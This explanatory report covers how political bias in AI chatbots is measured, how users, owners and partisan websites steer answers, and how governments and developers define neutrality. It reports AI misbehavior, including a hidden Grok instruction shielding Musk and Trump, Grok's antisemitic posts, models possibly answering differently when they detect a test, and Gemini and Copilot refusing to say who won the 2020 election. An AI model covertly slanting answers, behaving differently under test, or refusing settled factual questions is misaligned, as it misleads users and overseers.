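Chalkidis also compared two ways of writing test questions. Templated prompts fill a blank in a fixed sentence, such as "give me a description of [X]". Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the synthetic prompts, imitating examples of real users' questions. Chalkidis used both kinds to request information about climate change from GPT 5.4 mini without taking a side. Answers to the templated prompts scored −1.63 on average, most of the way toward urgent action, compared with −0.39 for the synthetic prompts.

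The wording of the templates explains most of this difference. To fit every template, the topic had to be a phrase such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that climate change calls for a response. Across 18 combinations of topic and task with neutral prompts, answers averaged 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts were templated and 0.07 when they were synthetic. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference. Someone could cite the templated results to call the model heavily slanted, or the synthetic results to defend it.

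The smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users see. Three people ranked the prompts for realism and found the synthetic ones about as believable as real ones, and the templated ones less so. Three AI models distinguished the templated prompts from the others even more sharply than the people did. This could matter if a model answers differently when it detects a test, though Chalkidis did not establish that it does. The comparison covers only two models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3.

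Reversing a question can change the results too. For *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 yes-or-no questions on economic and personal freedom, in which "yes" always meant more freedom. They showed each model sample answers from the left or the right and measured how far its own answers moved. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models moved further, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on similar questionnaires. A study that used only one version of the questions would have reached a different conclusion about the same models.

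### Is neutrality possible at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position. A commitment to neutrality favors some values, such as tolerance, over others, and taking no action tends to help the stronger side. The training text and the people who rate answers also have biases. Because models generate text partly at random, even one that is neutral on average can sometimes give a slanted answer.

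These arguments are not equally strong. If silence helps the stronger side, no answer has neutral effects, but neutrality can also mean applying the same rules to both sides. A referee who does this is neutral in a useful sense even though the better team usually wins. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways for developers to approximate it.

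Four of these apply to a single answer. A model can refuse to answer, offer related facts without answering directly, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, which can give everyone the same answer, match each user's politics, or disclose its general leanings. The last is to have many models with different leanings, so people can choose among them.

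Every option has drawbacks. Refusing to answer treats both sides alike only if the model refuses both sides' questions, and it can keep people from learning basic facts such as their legal rights. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and it can create false balance. Matching users' politics gives them answers they like, but if Democrats and Republicans get opposite answers, neither group can cite theirs as independent support.

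### An answer that both sides approve of

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an AI answer is neutral when people on each side of an issue approve of it equally and as much as possible, a standard Stray calls "maximum equal approval". Researchers look for that answer by surveying people on each side, so they don't have to find a neutral point. Stray modeled the definition on Wikipedia's policy of describing a dispute so that all the main participants can accept the account of their own view.

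Researchers first discard any answer if another one pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The first step is needed because both sides might equally dislike an answer.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* applied this definition to 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question. Five models with minimal instructions wrote one each, and GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for one side, one arguing for the other, and one giving each side a short paragraph. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer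 on each, without knowing which model had written it.

The table shows average approval, where 0 means strong disapproval and 1 strong approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
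| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both sides rated the balanced answers only 0.06 below answers that argued purely for their own side. This is encouraging, because people who disagree about a policy can apparently still agree on a good description of the dispute. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

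Liberals and conservatives also gave Grok's default answers nearly equal ratings, but both liked the balanced answers better. Grok's answers leaned in opposite directions on different issues, which the average doesn't show. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A model that leaned left on half of all issues and right on the other half would look neutral on average without giving a neutral answer to any question.

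Asking people whether an answer is fair is a limited test, because participants rated answers that argued only for their own side as about as fair as balanced ones. A user's impression that a chatbot is fair is therefore very weak evidence that it is, and researchers need ratings from people on both sides.

### When one side is wrong about the facts

All 20 issues were mainly about values. The researchers asked about taxing carbon emissions, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. Suppose someone applied the same rule to whether humans have caused most of the recent warming. In this invented example, 90% of people who accept that humans have done so approve of an accurate "yes", as do 20% of those who reject it. A reply that scientists are evenly divided gets 50% approval from each group. Both answers are on the Pareto frontier, and the rule selects the false one because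 its approval gap is zero. A more tactful accurate answer, with approval rates of 85% and 45%, would still lose.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* offers the defense that people will object to misleading arguments and so push the result toward accuracy. That may happen, but the researchers left the question for future work. They also argue that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. This is often true, but one group's sources can still be much better than the other's.

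Stray would normally leave out the case for a flat earth, because few people believe it, but would include it if the user believed it or if an important policy debate depended on it. This approach works for the flat earth but not for errors that millions of people believe, such as the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. On those questions, evidence has to determine the factual part of the answer, and equal approval can then help with the rest.

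Many questions mix facts and values. In May 2025 reporters and the climate scientist Andrew Dessler asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Grok called the threat serious but added that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". In another reply it blamed "extreme rhetoric on both sides". Dessler objected that Grok was repeating old arguments that did not deserve another hearing. To the extent that Grok treated these arguments as equal to the scientific evidence, its answer was false balance. ChatGPT answered yes and said that "urgent action is required". The evidence strongly supports the first claim, but the second also needs a value premise, which ChatGPT did not state.

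### How users get the answer they want

Someone can put the conclusion into the question, as the DOGE employee partly did by asking whether grants related "at all" to DEI. A question can also steer the answer without being obviously loaded. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini's answers leaned toward Ukraine by 0.79 points when a neutral request for information referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", compared with 0.06 for neutral synthetic prompts. The phrase affected the answers even though "invasion" is an accurate word.

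Users can also steer a model by giving it examples. Bianchi and colleagues put political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers before the question they wanted answered. The models' answers shifted, especially on economic questions, and shifted more as the number of examples rose from one to nine. A user who did this could post a screenshot of only the final question and answer.

Demanding a "yes" or "no" makes small shifts look large. If a change in wording raises a model's probability of answering "yes" from 48% to 52%, its most likely answer switches from "no" to "yes", although its behavior has barely changed. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, whose most likely answers changed markedly with the examples while the average probability of "yes" moved much less.

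A model may also shift its answers toward the user's position, though not equally for every user. When synthetic prompts requesting information took a pro-immigration position, GPT 5.4 mini's answers moved toward that position, to −0.78. When the prompts took a restrictionist position, the answers stayed practically neutral, at −0.04. On the adoption of AI, the model's answers moved toward both enthusiasts and skeptics. How well leading questions steer a model therefore depends on the topic and on which side the user takes.

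### Asking until the answer is right

Even if nobody changes a word of the question, repeated asking can produce the desired answer. Suppose a model says "yes" in 20% of separate conversations. The probability that ten conversations all produce "no" is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The probability of at least one "yes" is therefore

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Someone who asks a model the same question repeatedly and keeps only a "yes" has a genuine screenshot of an answer the model usually doesn't give. Even an answer that appears only 5% of the time has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 45 attempts. An opponent who wants a "no" will almost certainly get one too. An honest report would state how often each answer appeared, for example that the model said "yes" in two of ten attempts. The 4chan user who built a table from selected genetic variants made much the same kind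 of selection.

If many people each ask an AI a question only once, and those who like their answer are more likely to post it, the posted answers will be a misleading selection even though everyone has reported truthfully.

Stray demonstrated the problem by asking a model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and refreshing the page several times. One answer concluded that it was not a clear example of genocide, another that the evidence suggested it might be, and a third set out arguments on both sides. He used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so his test is weak evidence of how often leading chatbots contradict themselves. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same probability of a "yes". If a model almost always gives the same answer, as it should to a simple factual question, asking again will rarely produce a different one.

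Differences between attempts aren't always due to chance. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that answers also vary with the date and the user's subscription, location and language. An opponent who fails to reproduce a screenshot therefore can't conclude that it was fake.

### Steering by the owner

A chatbot's owner can change answers for every user at once. In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, for PolitiFact). An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said that the company had reversed it and that Musk was not involved.

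In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's pay. The company said someone had made an unauthorized change to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments, and the company briefly took it offline. By then xAI was publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders could see what had changed. The timing suggests the new wording contributed, but experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's training material probably played a part too. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant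 to user prompts".

The New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and published the results in September 2025. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left. Instructions can therefore change a chatbot's answers substantially without giving its owner precise control over them.

Owners can also use instructions to reduce slant. In a study by Westwood and colleagues, a simple request for neutrality made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. But in experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, system prompts telling models to take a left-wing or right-wing position had little effect on most of them, though GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did respond. The same kind of instruction can evidently work on one model and fail on another, so an owner who wants neutral answers has to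 test for neutrality after each change.

### Steering through sources

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a person who can't change a chatbot's instructions may still influence what it finds. This works best on subjects that few others write about, such as a local election. In September 2026 NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with questions about candidates and issues that had been covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right.

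Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), drawing on the analysts' own article in *Politico*, reports that the chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites published far more often. If so, a model with no political bias of its own could still give slanted answers because one side had published more.

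The 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the partisan sites had covered. The rankings are also rough, because each chatbot gave only 24 answers and the difference between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%) is two answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) adds that NewsGuard sells a tool that displays source ratings inside chatbots, and that the audit measured citations, not whether voters believed the answers.

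Before the midterm elections in November, NPR reported similar cases in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026). It found that ChatGPT used such sites in its answers about important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, was billed as a source of news on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the same Democratic candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

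The right had similar success with a website called the Ballot Brief. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, says one man built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

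Search engines have the same weakness, and sometimes do worse than chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a comparison, run with NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or didn't challenge a false premise, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. However, a page of search results shows readers several separate sources, while a chatbot combines them into one answer.

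## What happens when governments define neutral AI?

An owner can change a chatbot's politics without telling its users, so governments have a reason to set rules. But governments are also parties to many of the disputes people ask chatbots about. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has tried to define neutral AI, first as a buyer of models and then as a regulator of the companies that sell them to the public.

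### What federal agencies may buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

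People on the left or the right could accept these principles. But the order also names ideas that the administration finds objectionable, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names none associated with the right. Some of these ideas mix factual and political claims. For example, researchers can test whether employers call back applicants with typically Black names less often, but whether the result counts as systemic racism depends on how the term is defined.

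*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought (2025), turned the order into purchasing rules. The memo, numbered M-26-04 and dated 11 December, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Many developers already publish most of this.

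An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as paired requests on political topics. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The answer would cover changes made for Colorado or China, but not changes made to please Washington. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

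The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, applies to contracts in which AI is a predominant function. Contractors must test their models for bias on government-approved question sets, correct any systematic bias at their own expense, and normally repeat the checks every year. If they don't fix a problem, the department can withhold payment.

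The department also changed what counts as a violation. The executive order prohibits intentional partisan judgments, whereas the department's contract clause requires that a model not systematically favor any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behavior. A model that leans left only because of the text it learned from and the people who rated its answers would satisfy the order but violate the clause. Behavior is easier to judge than intentions because anyone with access to the model can test it. But if applied strictly, the clause would exclude most leading models, because tests have found that they lean left.

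The clause can also conflict with truth-seeking. Some people believe that Trump won the 2020 election, and an accurate answer, like the one America.gov first gave, puts that viewpoint at a disadvantage. Neither the order nor the clause provides a rule for such conflicts.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On the day of Vought's memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to replace differing state laws on AI with a single, light national policy. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The argument was that if Colorado made a company change a truthful answer, the state was making the company deceive its customers.

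The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Kevin Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that Colorado had by then repealed and replaced the law. Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised the FTC's previous, Democratic chair.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, sets out the FTC's reasoning. Companies present their systems as aiming for the best output that technology and resources allow, and consumers rely on this and rarely check the answers. A company that deliberately produces a worse answer to serve another goal may therefore be deceiving them, unless it discloses the goal. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), a notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The more a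 goal departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be.

The FTC said it was concerned about the pursuit of "undisclosed ideological objectives". *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that this could include training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The Department of Energy requires its contractors to test for demographic bias. A vendor could probably satisfy both by disclosing what it changed, but the agencies have different ideas of what distorts an answer.

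A month after the comment period closed on 31 July, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, another law firm's commentary, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Even with a final version, the FTC would only be telling companies how it intends to apply an existing law, and it would still have to prove deception in each case.

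### Is there an unaltered answer?

The phrase "truthful outputs" wrongly suggests that a model starts with a true answer of its own, which somebody may then alter. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that after the first stage of training, a model is "accurate" in the strict technical sense if it matches the statistical patterns of its training text. Asked whether immigration lowers wages, such a model might continue with an economist's summary, an angry forum post or three more questions. It becomes a usable assistant only through later training on graded answers, which depends on people's judgments.

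ZwillGen argues that accuracy itself results from what the FTC calls steering. The FTC excuses hallucinations (false statements that a model generates by mistake) as technological limitations. But developers choose how confident a model must be to give an answer instead of responding "I don't know", so they partly control how often it hallucinates.

Many questions also have no best answer for a company to depart from. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and neither list is wrong.

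Still, a company can make its model less accurate, even if people shape every version of it. Suppose it tests two versions on 1,000 factual questions with known answers, and the only difference is that one is instructed to avoid facts that embarrass a particular party. If the version without the instruction gets 920 right and the other gets 850, the instruction has reduced the number of correct answers by 70. It doesn't matter that people also shaped the better version, because the test compares both with the facts. The test would not work for a question like "Should immigration be cut?", because the two versions could disagree without either being less accurate.

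Anti-bias training can also make a model more or less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems, which worked worse on women and people with darker skin because most of the training pictures showed white men. Better training data made the systems more accurate. Other corrections reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender's model predicts perfectly who will repay, and 10% of applicants in one group will default, compared with 20% in another. The model would approve 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. A law requiring equal approval rates would force the lender to reject people who would repay or approve people who wouldn't. A legislature might still want equal rates because it considers them fairer, which is a value judgment. Colorado's original law required measures against discrimination, but not equal approval rates.

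### The case for acting on hidden steering

AI companies invite people to rely on their models. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the FTC's footnotes, in which xAI advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Researchers have measured slant in most leading models, and a user who sees a single answer is unlikely to notice it. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, argues that as AI systems increasingly shape how Americans get information, "their integrity becomes a consumer protection issue".

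In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Google apologized and paused the feature. A fair rule against undisclosed steering would have to cover both this case and the hidden instruction that shielded Musk and Trump in Grok's answers. But the FTC's examples, as critics quote them, concern progressive aims such as correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "equity".

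The government also has more freedom when it buys AI than when it regulates it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the FTC's proposal on free speech grounds, but they accept that the order on federal purchases "may well be permissible", because the government can generally choose which speech it adopts as its own.

### Claims about a model, not by it

Moriarty reads the FTC's proposal more narrowly than its language suggests. He thinks its legal theory covers what a company claims about its model, not what the model generates. A company could build a chatbot with a progressive agenda as long as it did not claim, expressly or by implication, that the chatbot had none, and the same would have to apply to a conservative one. On this reading, the proposal would be ordinary consumer protection. The FTC has already acted against companies for misrepresenting the accuracy of a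 tool that detects AI-written text and for claiming that a chatbot could replace a lawyer.

But the FTC also argues that companies implicitly promise answers free of ideology when they offer AI as a way to distill human knowledge and solve problems. This makes Moriarty's distinction hard to maintain in practice, because nearly every company would make this promise, and the FTC would probably have to examine a model's answers to decide whether its developer had broken it. Moriarty points out that the FTC once declined to treat mere silence about a product as deceptive, because that would expand the idea of deception "virtually without limits".

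He also finds the argument against state laws weak. If a prominent notice is enough to prevent deception, a company can obey a law like Colorado's original one, publish the notice, and comply with federal law too.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the administration's worry about fifty different sets of state rules, but Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue in *Comments of the R Street Institute* that the FTC repeats Colorado's mistake. To enforce its policy, officials would have to decide whether a company's code and its model's answers match the company's stated ideology. Purnell and Thierer expect future administrations to use this power to promote their own politics. They also compare chatbots to video games, whose makers don't have to tell buyers about any political message. That comparison is weak because few people play video games to get facts about legislation.

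Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make a better comparison with newspapers, which people read for facts. They argue that it would be outrageous for a federal agency to force a newspaper to change its editorial practices or print a notice that it puts ideology before accuracy. A future commission, they add, could use the same power against answers about climate science, vaccines or American history, which they would also oppose.

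These groups would accept some factual disclosures, such as a model's training sources or system prompt. The system prompt already exists, so publishing it would not force a company to describe its own values as a distortion. Executive Order 14319 already lets vendors disclose ideological judgments this way, so the administration and its critics are fairly close on this point. But a system prompt doesn't reveal a slant the model acquired in training, so users would still need test results.

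### China's rules and a Dutch test

China regulates generative AI services that companies offer to the public, not only those the government buys. Its *Interim Measures* on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. They also require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their models' answers. An earlier draft had gone further, requiring the generated content itself to be true and accurate.

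A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the political requirements. A provider prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and heroes. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

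Counting refusals is mechanically objective, but the Chinese government decides which views are unacceptable, so the procedure enforces a political position. In September 2025, a US government testing center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The US government is China's rival and not a neutral judge, but China's rules give reason to expect a difference in that direction.

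The American measures are much weaker. A company that loses a federal contract can still sell its model to everyone else, and it can challenge the FTC in court. But maintaining separate versions costs money, so a company might give the public whatever version the agencies accept.

The Dutch data protection authority instead tested chatbots for one use, voting advice, and published the results. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it compared advice from four chatbots with established online voting guides, which match people's views to party positions. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance of GreenLeft and Labor first, regardless of what the user had asked. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies behind them to prevent this use.

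As with Grok's answers, averaging left and right might have hidden the problem. The Dutch authority could detect it because voting advice has a usable standard, which is that a voter who agrees with one party's positions should be told about that party. The standard isn't perfect, since the people who write a voting guide choose which issues to include. But the authority didn't have to define a neutral model, and anyone who distrusted its findings could criticize the comparison.

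### Would certification make an answer better proof?

A company whose model had met an agency's requirements under the American rules could advertise the fact, even though the rules do not create a certificate of neutrality. A politician could then cite "the AI that the government approved as unbiased". DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people read that it favored the opposing party, so official approval might make a model more persuasive. But they did not test official approval, and its effect would probably depend on the audience. Few Americans have much trust in the federal government's information about politics, and opponents of an administration might take its approval as a sign of bias.

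Approval would also mislead people about individual answers. A model passes by doing well across a set of test questions, but a politician cites one answer, possibly after trying several wordings. Suppose tests correctly show that 95% of a model's answers to political questions have no slant. A campaigner who asks 100 such questions can expect about five slanted answers, and those that favor the campaign may be the most useful to it. The government's approval would seem to apply to those answers too.

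The Department of Energy tried to prevent one misuse by making contractors acknowledge that AI outputs are "advisory only" and do not replace human judgment in government decisions with legal or significant effects. But that wording is in a contract with the vendor, who is often not the one citing the answer. When DOGE canceled the humanities grants, a government employee copied ChatGPT's replies into a column headed "DEI Rationale".

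## What do developers tell their models to do on contested questions?

AI companies wrote rules for political questions before governments tried to. A developer applies its rules in training and again in the system prompt. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes its rulebook, the Model Spec, partly so that more people can understand AI and help shape it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic gives narrower instructions in the system prompts for its own apps, such as the one of 9 November 2026 in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

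### Where the rules separate facts from values

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025, which the company has since revised, tells ChatGPT to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the best evidence (OpenAI, 2025). On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it tells ChatGPT to describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance, but to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

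One sample answer in the Model Spec addresses whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. It gives extra revenue and fairness as arguments for an increase and the possible loss of investment as an argument against, then notes that the decision depends partly on society's values. Quoted in full, the answer would be hard to use as proof for either side.

Anthropic tells Claude to state settled facts plainly and to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

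Under both approaches, someone has to decide which questions belong in which category. Many opponents of abortion believe it violates the right to life, and many supporters believe a ban violates women's rights. If ChatGPT applied OpenAI's human rights exception for either group, it would take that group's side. If it applied the exception for neither, it would still be treating abortion as a different kind of question from slavery, which some people on both sides would dispute.

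Scientific consensus can also be hard to judge. Many American geneticists had doubts about eugenics in the early 1920s but did not publish them until after the Immigration Act of 1924 had passed. A model trained on the scientific literature of 1923 could easily have presented eugenics as settled because those doubts were still unpublished.

OpenAI's rule for topics with several perspectives has a similar difficulty. ChatGPT should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but millions of people can believe a view that has almost no evidence behind it. On purely factual questions, the Model Spec puts evidence first. It is less clear what ChatGPT should do when a popular factual error is part of an argument about policy.

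### Opinions the model keeps to itself

If a user asks ChatGPT whether it believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinion and offer to explain the different views. Anthropic's instructions don't require Claude to deny having opinions on a contested topic, but they let it decline to share them, as a professional might with a client. Askell and Carlsmith's reason is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

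They also condemn "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. A model can still keep its opinion private, because a user who hears "I'd rather not say" knows that it has given no verdict. If the model instead says that the matter is complex, the user may not know whether it really is.

xAI has gone the other way. In July 2025, after users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering, the company told it to rely on independent analysis. If users asked for its preferences, Grok was to give its "own reasoned perspective". That makes Grok more useful to someone who wants a verdict to post, though no more likely to be right about values.

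In its guidance for the Gemini app, Google calls for a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without offering one. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue. During the 2024 election campaign, Google and Microsoft had their chatbots decline to answer many questions about elections. In June 2024, *Wired* found that neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would say who had won the 2020 US presidential election.

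Under OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, ChatGPT should never avoid a topic only because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards such a refusal as a kind of agenda. This rule is better for a question like who won an election, because the answer is a matter of record and a refusal suggests that it is in doubt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users ask for one side of an argument. ChatGPT, for example, should write a case for limiting buildings to three stories if asked. Claude should also write this kind of case, but present it as the one supporters would make and end with opposing views or disputed evidence, even when it agrees with the position.

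Anthropic also gives Claude detailed rules about elections. If someone asks who a politician is, Claude should report what the person has said and done, favorable or not, without volunteering arguments from critics or supporters. It may tell a voter which candidate fits the voter's stated priorities, but it should not name a party or fill out a ballot. Anthropic permits a limited form of the voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority wanted companies to prevent.

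### When someone demands one word

The companies differ most clearly over demands for a one-word answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI says ChatGPT should answer "Yes", and counts a long reply about the question's complexity as a violation because it sees no real moral ambiguity there.

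In another example, a user insists that ChatGPT pick a side in an unspecified debate. The approved reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". ChatGPT should also remind users who press it this way that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. The joke makes it obvious that the choice is arbitrary, but someone could crop a screenshot to show only the "YES".

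In April 2026, Anthropic added a rule that Claude can decline to give a one-word answer on complex or contested issues and explain why one would not be appropriate. The programmer Simon Willison, who follows changes to Claude's prompts, described the rule as a guard against a popular "screenshot attack", in which users force a model to say yes or no to a controversial question. xAI's published instructions have included a similar rule, which lets Grok ignore the required format if a subjective political question forces a partisan response.

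Refusing to give a short answer makes it harder to get a misleading quotation, but a campaigner can post the refusal as evidence that Claude won't condemn something. The model also has to identify correctly which questions are contested, because one word is enough to answer "Did Joe Biden win the 2020 election?" but not "Was he a good president?"

### How OpenAI tests ChatGPT

Rules don't show how a model behaves, so companies also test for bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, many of them from the platforms of the main American parties. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged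 conservative prompt begins, "Our country is being invaded".

GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- repeating and amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores indicating less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero. Models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions pulled answers further from neutral than charged conservative questions did.

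OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations are not about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias under the same estimate. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, up to 250,000 responses a day could show signs of bias, which would give people who want to post a slanted answer many to choose from.

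### One pair of prompts in Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses the paired method, with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers.

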